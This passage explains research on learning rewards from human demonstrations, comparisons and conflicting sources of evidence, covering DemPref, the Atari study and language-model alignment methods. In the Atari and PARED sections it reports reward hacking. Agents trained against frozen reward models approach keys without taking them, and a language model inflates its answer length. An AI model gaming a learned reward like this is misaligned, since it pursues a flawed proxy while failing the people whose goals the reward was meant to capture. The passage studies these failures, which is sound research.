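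But suppose the person wants the arm low, and it stayed high only because the controls were clumsy. Suppose the robot also trusts the demonstration much more, so its belief becomes 0.495, 0.495, 0.005 and 0.005. Asking "high or low?" would now provide only 0.08 bits of information on average. If the robot asks only questions that it expects to provide more than 0.1 bits, it will ask about the box, learn the answer and stop. It ends up 99% sure of the wrong height and never asks the one question that would expose the mistake. Without the demonstration, it would have asked both questions and got both right.

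| Belief after the demonstration | Value of "high or low?" | Asked at a cost of 0.1 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 (no demonstration) | 1 bit | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.72 bits | Yes |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.08 bits | No |

This is the simplest form of circularity. The right reward is on the robot's list, unlike in the swimming-pool example, and a single answer would be enough to identify it.

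The robot's arithmetic is correct, but it trusts the demonstration too much. If it really were right 99% of the time in such cases, asking would usually waste the person's time. More demonstrations can make the overconfidence worse. DemPref treats them as independent, so four demonstrations that each favour "high" by only 4 to 1 together favour it by 256 to 1, which would reduce the question's value to 0.04 bits. If the same clumsy controls caused all four, they should count for little more than one.

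A lower penalty per question would help, but the robot would also ask more pointless questions. Another weakness is that bits measure only uncertainty, not the stakes. A 1% chance of being wrong about the height matters more if there is a vase on the table. A rule based on value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome, would account for the vase.

The proof that the robot should stop exactly when no question is worth its cost also has a gap. It assumes that no later question can be worth more than the best one available now, but a surprising answer can make the next question worth much more. Suppose there is a 1 in 80 chance that the robot's favourite reward is wrong, and two other rewards are equally likely to be right instead. Asking whether the favourite is right gains 0.097 bits and has a cost of 0.1, so the robot stops under the rule. But if the answer were no, the next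 question would gain a full bit. That possibility makes asking slightly better than stopping.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule on simulated people and found that it stopped near the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest. But the robot's own beliefs determine that value, so the test could not show whether a robot had stopped because it was confidently wrong.

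Palan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called iterated correction. The person ranked three paths: the two the robot had generated and the demonstration. The top-ranked path then took the demonstration's place in the next question. This lets the person tell the robot that a path is better than the one they demonstrated. In simulations, iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. On a driving task with a poor demonstration, the robot did as well after 10 questions with iterated correction as it did after far more than 25 without it. The method can't help once the robot has stopped asking questions.

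### What the tests found

Palan and colleagues first tested whether demonstrations reduce the number of questions a robot needs to ask. They simulated people with known weights, ran each condition eight times and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. These tests chose questions by volume removal, so they provide no evidence about the later method of choosing them by information gain.

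| Simulated task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions needed to match this with no demonstration | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 | Better, but only in the first 10 questions |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 | Better |
| Reaching with the Fetch arm | 10 | 20 | Worse, though still better than none |

One demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 questions. The Fetch result is a milder case of the problem with the clumsy controls. Good demonstrations are harder to produce with the Fetch arm, so extra demonstrations concentrated the robot's belief further from the truth, and the robot needed more questions to correct it. Palan and colleagues recommended using a single demonstration, which had helped in all three tasks.

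They then asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch arm in two ways. In one, the person gave five demonstrations with a keyboard, and the robot learned only from those, using inverse reinforcement learning. In the other, the person gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The researchers chose these numbers because, with simulated people, they had led the two methods to learn about equally well.

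The participants thought DemPref's robot did the task better, and they preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). The robot that had only demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. It had put too much weight on avoiding the box, and in one of the test layouts the box was closer than it had been in training. The comparison supports adding questions to demonstrations, but it doesn't show what the demonstration added, because nobody trained the robot with questions alone.

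Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), even though many of them struggled with the keyboard. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait. One also had trouble understanding what the questions were trying to find out.

### Missing features and neural networks

DemPref can work only if the designers have listed everything the person cares about. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested what happens when the list is incomplete. They simulated 500 people who cared to different degrees about three features. Each gave one demonstration and answered 10 questions. When DemPref was given all three features, it did better than Mehta and Losey's own method. When they left one out of DemPref's list, it got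 worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted every answer in terms of the two features it had.

Mehta and Losey's method starts without a list of features. It trains three neural networks to score each demonstration higher than slightly altered versions of the same path. It does the same with corrections, in which the person pushes the moving arm onto a better course. To choose a question, the robot looks for two paths where each network scores one clearly higher than the other, but the networks differ on which one. The three networks replace DemPref's belief over weights.

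In simulations where the robot received six inputs in total, it learned more from two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than from six inputs of only one or two kinds. Corrections may help because, as in iterated correction, the person is reacting to what the robot has actually learned. Fifteen people who tried the method on a real robot arm thought it learned better than three alternatives, but, as with DemPref, they didn't find it significantly easier to use.

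Three networks give only a rough picture of what the robot doesn't know, and training many more takes a lot of compute. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a less compute-intensive way to use information gain with a neural reward model. A network has too many parameters to maintain an exact belief about all of them, so the method tracks uncertainty about a much smaller number of combinations of parameters. It can then draw as many plausible reward models as it needs and calculate how much it would learn from each question. On simulated control tasks, it needed no more comparisons than the four methods it was tested against, and it ran much faster. This makes it more practical to choose good questions, but a network can still be confidently wrong in the same way as a belief over three weights.

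### What comparisons add

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much each kind of evidence can narrow the possible rewards when the person never makes mistakes. Unlimited comparisons narrow them further than unlimited demonstrations do. A perfect demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point, but it doesn't show which of two mediocre paths is better. A comparison can show that, and its two paths can also have different starting points.

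With only a few inputs, the ranking is reversed. In a small grid world with two features, a single demonstration ruled out most of the possible rewards, and later ones changed little. Comparisons ruled out far fewer at first and caught up after about 15 to 20. This supports DemPref's choice to start with demonstrations when they are good. But neither kind of evidence was always enough, because even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave possible rewards that produce the wrong behaviour in another.

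Demonstrators are often good at some parts of a task and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen who reliably avoids the stove but sometimes forgets to avoid the people. If the robot bases its initial belief on these demonstrations, it learns the errors too and has to use its first questions to correct them.

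Their remedy is to trust only part of each demonstration. An earlier method detects which features the person neglected by measuring how the features vary across demonstrations, and a language model identifies which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes that the irrelevant ones don't matter, and erases what it inferred about the neglected ones. Choosing questions by information gain then leads it to ask about the neglected features. If the robot with the clumsy controls recognised height as neglected, the answer to "high or low?" would again provide a full bit of information, so the robot would ask.

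The robot also tells the person which features to focus on when answering. In simulations, the corrected starting belief improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the corrected belief and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together.

The method depends on the robot noticing which features the person neglected. It can do this when the demonstrations are inconsistent, but if clumsy controls kept the arm equally high every time, the robot would probably conclude that the person had taught height well. It would then keep its wrong belief about height and ask about other features. The method also depends on people following the robot's explanations. After asking someone to consider only the distance to people, the robot interprets the answer as if nothing else had influenced it, so a person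 who was still thinking about the stove would teach it something false.

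## Game-playing agents and language models trained on demonstrations and comparisons

DemPref only had to weigh a handful of features its designers had listed. A year earlier, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI had combined demonstrations and comparisons in a harder setting. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a neural network had to learn the reward from the screen images of Atari video games. The paper built on the work of Christiano and colleagues, whose agents had learned several of the same games from comparisons alone.

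Learning from comparisons alone is slow, since a person provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. It also depends on the agent doing something worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of traps, an agent that presses buttons at random scores no points in nearly every clip, so an annotator has little reason to prefer one clip over another.

### How the Atari agent learned

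An expert game tester recorded between three and nine rounds of each game. Training then took these steps:

1. The agent learned to imitate the recordings.
2. The agent played, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. In some versions, the researchers added 1,000 automatic comparisons. They paired each of the agent's clips with a random clip from the recordings and labelled the recording as better.
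4. A reward model learned to predict all these judgements, and the agent studied the recordings again, this time with predicted rewards attached.
5. The agent practised for 100,000 steps to raise its predicted reward. The annotator then compared clips from this practice, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. This step was repeated 500 times.

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. The recordings lasted between 12 and 84 minutes per game. In most experiments, a program replaced the annotator and chose whichever clip earned more points, but the agent had no access to the score.

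DemPref used demonstrations to choose which questions to ask. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, because choosing those on which several reward models disagreed had not helped. Their demonstrations improved the questions indirectly, by making the agent play better. For example, an agent that can already get through the first room of a maze produces clips that an annotator can learn to tell apart.

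### What each source contributed

The table gives average scores in seven of the nine games, after the full schedule of simulated comparisons. The last column includes the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Game tester | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
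| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, and in every game except Private Eye according to its results. The paper calls the agent superhuman in Pong and Enduro, meaning that it outscored one game tester, who lost at Pong by eight points on average. The agent's Breakout averages were also above the tester's, but they varied a lot depending on whether it discovered how to tunnel behind the wall.

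Demonstrations helped most where comparisons alone had failed. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A single recorded round gave a significant improvement, much as one demonstration was enough for DemPref. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The recorded demonstrations could also hold the agent back. The tester played Enduro rather poorly, and agents did better without the recordings. With the recordings, further comparisons did not raise the score. The algorithm kept the recordings in memory permanently and kept pushing the agent to value the tester's actions above all others, so later feedback could never fully override them. Phasing out this pressure during training helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent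 depended on the recordings.

The automatic comparisons assume that the tester's play is always better than the agent's early play. They improved performance in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but made it worse in Breakout, because the tester never tunnelled behind the wall. In Private Eye, adding ordinary comparisons to imitation made performance much worse unless the automatic ones were also included.

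### What happened when the feedback stopped

The researchers then took the reward model from a successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. During training, the agent's predicted reward rose while its real score fell sharply.

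Ibarz and colleagues trace this reward hacking to the reward model predicting rewards at slightly the wrong time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns points only rarely, for example by picking up a key. A comparison shows that something in a 1.7-second clip was good, but not which moment, so the reward model might predict a reward slightly too early, while the player is still approaching the key. This error is harmless as long as the agent always goes on to take the key, so clips of such an agent would never reveal it. But a new agent could discover that repeatedly approaching the key without taking it earns more predicted reward than playing the game.

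Labels on old behaviour also fail on new behaviour for a more general reason. A reward model is accurate only for situations like those in the labelled clips, and elsewhere its predictions are guesses. Training steers the agent towards the behaviours the model overestimates most. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours, all of them worthless, and the model's guesses about them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point. The guesses are right on average, but the highest one will typically be more than three points too high, and the agent will choose that behaviour.

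When feedback continues, the new behaviour soon appears in the clips. The annotator prefers clips in which the player takes the key, and the reward model learns this preference. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but they found persistent hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

DemPref's robot stopped asking questions once its confidence was high enough, so it could remain 99% confident in the wrong height. The Atari annotator kept receiving clips however confident the reward model was, although by the end they came at only about a tenth of the initial rate. The clips also showed the agent's current behaviour, so the annotator would eventually see the effects of a confident error that changed that behaviour, even if nobody suspected the error.

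Annotators' feedback on the agent's behaviour catches the reward model's overestimates much better than its underestimates. If the reward model overrates something, the agent does it and the annotator sees the result. If the model underrates something, the agent avoids it, and the annotator may never see a clip that could correct the mistake. Demonstrations can help correct some of these underestimates, because they show good behaviour that the agent would not have tried.

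### Why a program gave better feedback than people

The frozen-feedback test used a simulated annotator that always had access to the game score. When contractors compared the clips instead, the agent did better only in Beamrider, about equally well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Part of the reason was that people carelessly mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which made little difference in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. People also judged clips by things the game didn't score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the player died, although dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes missed the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart.

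Annotators also seemed to favour clips in which the agent was exploring in a particular direction. This led to what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless movements.

The comparison is a little unfair to people, because performance was measured by the game score, which the program could read. Someone who would rather the player stayed alive isn't making a mistake. But presumably nobody wanted a player that does nothing or deliberately drops the ball, and these failures happened even though feedback continued throughout training. Continued feedback can correct a reward model that has misjudged what the annotator prefers, but it doesn't help when the annotator consistently prefers the wrong clips.

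Even error-free comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than another. A choice between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between clips worth 10 and 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to surface, partly because comparisons didn't show how much more it would earn by bringing divers up than by shooting enemies. It scored about 500 points, while an agent trained with demonstrations and the real score got 12,400.

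### Language models that learn from both sources together

Language-model developers also use demonstrations and comparisons, but usually in sequence. InstructGPT, for example, was trained first on example answers and then with a reward model learned from comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* that this wastes data, because the reward model learns only from the comparisons even though the example answers are also evidence of what people want.

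Their alternative is to learn one reward from both. Suppose a language model starts out as π₀ and then maximizes a reward r, with a penalty for drifting away from π₀. With the penalty's strength set to one, the ideal result is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer))

So each candidate reward implies how likely the trained model would be to write each example answer. The method looks for a reward that makes the example answers likely and predicts the comparisons well, alternating between improving the reward and improving the language model. DemPref combines the two kinds of data in much the same way, but it also tracks uncertainty about the reward. In the published version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), the joint method outperformed existing methods by large margins on language tasks and simulated robots. It helped most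 when there was far more of one kind of data than the other.

Training in sequence also makes the model gradually forget what it learned first. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They proved that for some datasets, training in sequence does not get close to the best compromise between demonstrations and comparisons, however long it continues. The proof uses a simplified model and assumes that training on comparisons comes first, the reverse of InstructGPT's order.

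One alternative to training on example answers and comparisons in sequence is to toss a weighted coin at each training step and learn from one or the other. In a test on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, GPT-4 Turbo rated the resulting model's answers above reference answers in 86–88% of cases, compared with 57–66% for training in sequence. Optimizing both objectives at every step gave similar results but took up to 58% longer, while the coin toss added almost no time.

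Forgetting can be less severe. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a model on comparisons about harmlessness and then on comparisons about helpfulness. The second stage shrank the model's margin in favour of harmless answers by 24% and raised its accuracy on helpfulness from 38% to 58%. With other data, the second stage left the earlier preferences stable or strengthened them.

Some forgetting may also be desirable. Fernando and colleagues measure success by how well the model fits both sources, which treats both as correct. If the example answers contain a mistake and the comparisons correct it, the model should forget the mistake. In Enduro, the agent would have played better if it could have forgotten what it learned from the tester.

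### Rewards from demonstrations alone

If demonstrations contain so much information about values, a language model may not need human comparisons. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated comparisons automatically, as in the Atari study. They paired each example answer with the language model's own answer, labelled the example as better, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then trained the language model against this reward model, had it produce new answers, and repeated the process.

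The first experiment tested the new method on a model with 1 billion parameters that summarized texts. The examples came from a larger model that had already been trained on human comparisons, so the experiment still relied on them indirectly. The small model's summaries beat the larger one's 24% of the time after plain imitation and 33% after the new method. In a second experiment, on dialogues, the reward model's average accuracy on a standard set of comparisons rose from 56% to 70%. Its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, perhaps because ordinary dialogues give little evidence about when to refuse.

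Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, made the learned reward simple enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the share of the answer on each of five topics, and the answer's length. A small classifier learns to tell the example answers from those of the model being trained. An answer's reward is log D, where D is the classifier's probability that it is an example. PARED trains the model to increase this reward and keeps refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers.

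The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 4,000 example answers, half written for adults and half for children. A second AI judged the trained model's answers against the original model's, and the researchers left out ties.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Imitation only | 79.0% |
| Imitation, then maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
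| Imitation, then DPO with examples labelled as better | 82.0% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED worked best when added to imitation, so the examples contained information that the model had not learned through imitation. Simply maximizing the two scores made the model worse than it was after imitation, but the same method outperformed PARED on another model (75.9% against 61.8%).

PARED also reproduced the frozen-feedback result. The classifier initially learned to score longer answers higher. When the researchers froze it after the imitation stage, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of words), although the examples averaged 532. By then the classifier rated an example above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time, and the win rate was 58.1%. With refitting, the answers stayed at around 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. When the researchers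 removed length from the eight features, freezing made almost no difference, so a frozen reward does harm only if the model can exploit it.

The old examples showed that the model had become too wordy, so PARED's reward could be corrected without anyone judging the new answers. But the examples can only show that the model has moved away from them, in ways that the eight features measure. They can't show that an example was bad, and the signal fades as the model's answers come to resemble them. Comparisons don't have this limit, which is how the Pong agent could beat its demonstrator.

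The evidence that demonstrations could replace human judgement is also indirect, because GPT-5.1 wrote PARED's examples for this experiment, and such models have learned from human feedback. A reward inferred from demonstrations is more promising as a starting point that feedback can improve, and Zeng and colleagues propose combining their method with the usual comparisons as a next step. The Atari study had already tried a simple version of this, with results that depended on the demonstrator. The automatic comparisons gave the reward model a useful start in three hard-to-explore games, but in Breakout thousands of later comparisons did not fully make up for a demonstrator who had missed the best strategy.

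## What an AI should believe when two sources of evidence about values conflict

In Breakout, the game tester's recordings and the later comparisons favoured different ways of playing, and how the agent played depended partly on how heavily the training weighted each. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) ask in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* what a system should believe when its sources conflict. Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from language may be sure she prefers toast, while one that learns from choices may be just as sure she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. Alice may have said toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake.

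### Why multiplying the evidence goes wrong

Suppose a system combines the two sources by Bayes' rule, multiplying their probabilities under each possible reward. It starts at 50/50 between toast and cake, and assumes that people name their real preference 99.9% of the time and choose it 95% of the time, as in the noisy-choice formula at β = 3. Alice says she wants toast, then eats cake three times.

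| What Alice prefers | Chance of her statement | Chance of three cakes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.999 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.00086 |

The system is 89% sure that she prefers cake. If she had eaten only two cakes, it would have been 71% sure that she prefers toast. A fourth cake would make it 99.4% sure that she prefers cake, which is confident enough for DemPref's robot to stop asking questions. The result also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the designer had assumed that people name their real preference 99.99% of the time, the system would slightly favour toast after three cakes.

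Before Alice spoke, the system would have given this combination of words and choices a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Such a low probability is a strong sign that one of the system's assumptions is wrong. But Bayes' rule rescales the products so that they add up to one, which removes this sign and preserves only the relative size of the two tiny probabilities.

Multiplying can work well when the sources are separate attempts to describe the same thing. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then multiplied the likelihoods. People took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one function for all the environments, and the gap between the robot's behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments was 69.8% smaller. But the method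 assumes that people's mistakes in different environments are independent, and participants in the grid-world study could see the behaviour they were supposed to produce. Alice's case is harder because her error, whichever it is, is systematic.

### Reading a written reward in context

Both teams built on inverse reward design, a method that treats a reward function written by a person as evidence about what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She forgets that there might be lava. Their method assumes that

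P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the training environment)

where the written reward determines how the robot behaves in training. There was no lava in training, so a true reward that penalizes lava explains what she wrote as well as one that doesn't. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava.

In grid-world tests, the robot sampled rewards from its belief and planned for the worst of them. It reliably avoided lava in simple versions, but had more trouble when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into known types. In one test, one sensor registered lava as the target and another registered it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive onto the lava, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

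The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution would be to ask the designer more questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the belief over rewards to choose those questions.

### A broader belief

Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the AI put off deciding which source is right and adopt a broader belief. It should still do useful things in the meantime. For example, a household robot shouldn't have to learn how a person likes their walls painted before it bakes a cake. But the AI should ask questions and avoid steps that would rule out something the person might want.

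"Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources" lists four properties that a belief based on two conflicting sources should have. Each source may be right about some features and wrong about others, so the belief should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. It should also include compromises between the sources. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the belief should lead to it too, so that a robot doesn't ask whether to use soap on the dishes. Finally, the behaviours that the two sources recommend should be about equally likely, so that one source doesn't dominate just because its numbers are larger.

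Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds a belief by repeating these steps:

1. Pick a random proportion, such as 30%.
2. Simulate a set of behaviours, with 30% coming from an agent that pursues the first source's reward and 70% from one that pursues the second's.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set, and add it to the belief.

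A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") also simulates agents whose rewards take some weights from one source and some from the other.

| Property | Adding the two rewards | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes every mix of the sources' weights | No | No | Yes |
| Includes compromises between the sources | No | Not if they conflict on several features | Yes |
| Keeps to what the sources agree on | Only if they agree on all behaviour | Yes, feature by feature | Only if every mix of weights also agrees |
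| Balances the two behaviours | No | Yes | Yes |

No method has all four properties in full, because a belief that includes more possibilities gives less guidance about what to do. MIRD does guarantee that, in the environment where it was built, an agent that follows any reward in the belief will do at least as well on average, by the person's true reward, as one that follows the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is weak if both sources are bad.

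### Choosing a flight

Suppose Alice tells her assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheap ones. The assistant infers a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour from her statement, and −9 per dollar and −1 per hour from her bookings. It has four flights to choose from.

| Flight | Score from her statement | Score from her bookings | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
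| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | More than $3 |

Her statement implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her bookings imply 11 cents. Any of the four flights could be best, depending on where between those amounts the value lies, so the assistant should ask her before it books.

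The assistant should ask whether she would pay $4 more to arrive three hours sooner, because her answer would show whether the best flight is one of the two cheaper ones or one of the two faster ones. One more comparison would then identify it. The assistant could instead identify it with a single question by asking how much an hour is worth to her. The more obvious question, whether she prefers the cheapest flight or the fastest, is less useful because the $2 flight could still be best whichever she picked.

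Bayes' rule could make the assistant far too sure of a compromise. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested, for comparison, a method that assumes each source reports the true weights with random, normally distributed error. With their experimental settings, an assistant using this method would average the two rewards to −5 per dollar and −5 per hour, and be 92% sure of the $2 flight, which neither source recommends. The disagreement between the sources would not make it any less sure of the average weights.

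MIRD has the opposite problem. Its rewards lead to mixtures of what the two sources recommend, so it hardly considers the $2 and $6 flights. If half the simulated travellers take the cheapest flight and half take the fastest, a single reward that explains all their choices must treat both spending money and losing time as good, since otherwise a compromise would score higher. Given different flights, the assistant might then book a slow, expensive one. MIRD-IF handles this example better because some of its simulated travellers care equally about a dollar and an hour, so they take the $2 flight.

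### The price of caution

The experiments took place in a toy kitchen. The agent could turn flour into either pasta or dough, and dough into either cake or toast, but couldn't undo these steps. Its planner penalized actions that would leave it less able to do well later under the rewards in its belief.

In one test, the first source strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. MIRD's agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. MIRD-IF's agent left the flour unused, because both strong preferences might have been errors. The better choice depends on how reliable the sources are.

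When both sources favoured cake, the agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF baked a cake. The agent that assumed normally distributed errors did not, because it still assigned a probability of about 22% to cake being bad.

In the last test, one source favoured toast and the other favoured cake, but with a smaller weight. An agent that added the two rewards always made toast. The agents using MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to choose toast because of its larger weight, and they often made dough and stopped there. But sometimes they did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step had wrongly inferred that dough was bad.

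These agents never asked questions, so the experiments show that a broader belief can keep options open but not that it leads to better questions.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

In the test where both sources favoured cake, one source was the state of the kitchen, which already contained a cake that a person had probably made.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, introduced a method for learning from this kind of evidence, which also lies behind the spotless carpet that Jeon and colleagues described. For each possible reward, the method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state:

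P(state | reward) = sum over possible pasts of P(past | reward)

Suppose a person who doesn't care about a vase would break it on one in ten walks across the room. If the vase is still intact after 20 walks, the probability that the person cares about it rises from 50% to 89%. If nobody walks near the vase, the probability stays at 50%, because the vase would be intact whether or not the person cares about it.

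Simulated robots showed both effects. When Alice told a robot to go to a door but didn't mention the vase in the middle of the room, it walked around the vase. In another test, the robot had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket and harvested more. A robot that merely avoided changing things would have left the remaining apples on the trees. But when the vase was far from Alice's usual route, the robot broke it. The robot avoided that vase if it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered routes on which she could have broken it.

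The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks people have been there. Two apples in a basket suggest Alice wants apples if she has had only a few minutes to pick them, but not if she has had all year. And people want some things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air.

The original method had to go through every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead trained neural networks to simulate people's actions backwards in time. Its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

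Evidence from the state of a room will often conflict with instructions, since it favours leaving the room as it is and most instructions require changing something. Shah and colleagues added the rewards from the two sources together with a tuned weight, but suggested that the robot might do better to ask Alice about the conflict.

### Learning why people's words and choices differ

A system could try to find out why the sources conflict, instead of broadening its belief. If it knew that Alice gives in to cake when she is hungry, it could give less weight to the choices she makes then. Economists face the same problem when they combine surveys with data on what people did. The model in *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) allows people's predictions of their own choices to differ systematically from the choices they make.

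Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that ignores the student's overconfidence might conclude that the student wanted to miss the deadline.

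Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so the researchers assumed that each person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the system already knows what they want in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how simulated people with various biases turned rewards into actions in small grid worlds, and the system used this network to infer unknown rewards.

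| What the system assumed | Share of the possible reward it achieved |
|---|---|
| People are optimal | 67% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% |
| People are close to optimal, with biases to learn | 86% |
| The true reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, with biases to learn | 90% |
| Only that people plan in the same way across tasks | 3% |

Learning the biases helped, but only with some initial assumptions. The network also planned less precisely than an exact planner. When the simulated person was optimal, the network achieved about 87% and the exact planner 98%. The paper concludes that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but its full results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner did better than the network for all six simulated people who acted without random noise, but it achieved only about 9% for two of the noisy ones, which lowered its overall average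 to 72%.

Knowing a person's bias can even make their behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person stays away from a hole whatever they want, but an optimist risks it to head for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which reward that is.

But researchers still have to decide which kinds of error to consider. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a standard of rationality that allows for mistakes but gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. This standard might favour Alice's statement over a hasty decision to have a slice of cake. People may also still be learning what to do, so their early choices can mislead. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some methods can recover such a person's reward under certain assumptions, and that no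 such guarantee is possible in other cases.

A language model may already have learned about many human biases from text. Horter, Markham and colleagues used a language model to estimate the chance that a bias influenced each comparison (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026). When the chance was high, they lowered β for that comparison so that it had less effect on the reward model.

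One test of the method used questions designed to trigger known biases, with artificial labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time, since giving every label the same weight can't overturn a majority. A model trained with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

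The gain depended on whether the judging model could detect the bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted β improved results by over 80 percentage points. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one percentage point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where the judge's judgements were reversed.

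### Six kinds of evidence at once

With more than two sources, an AI could average them in the hope that their errors cancel out. Metz and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and cars. They trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. Then they averaged the models' predictions, in one version giving more weight to the more certain predictions.

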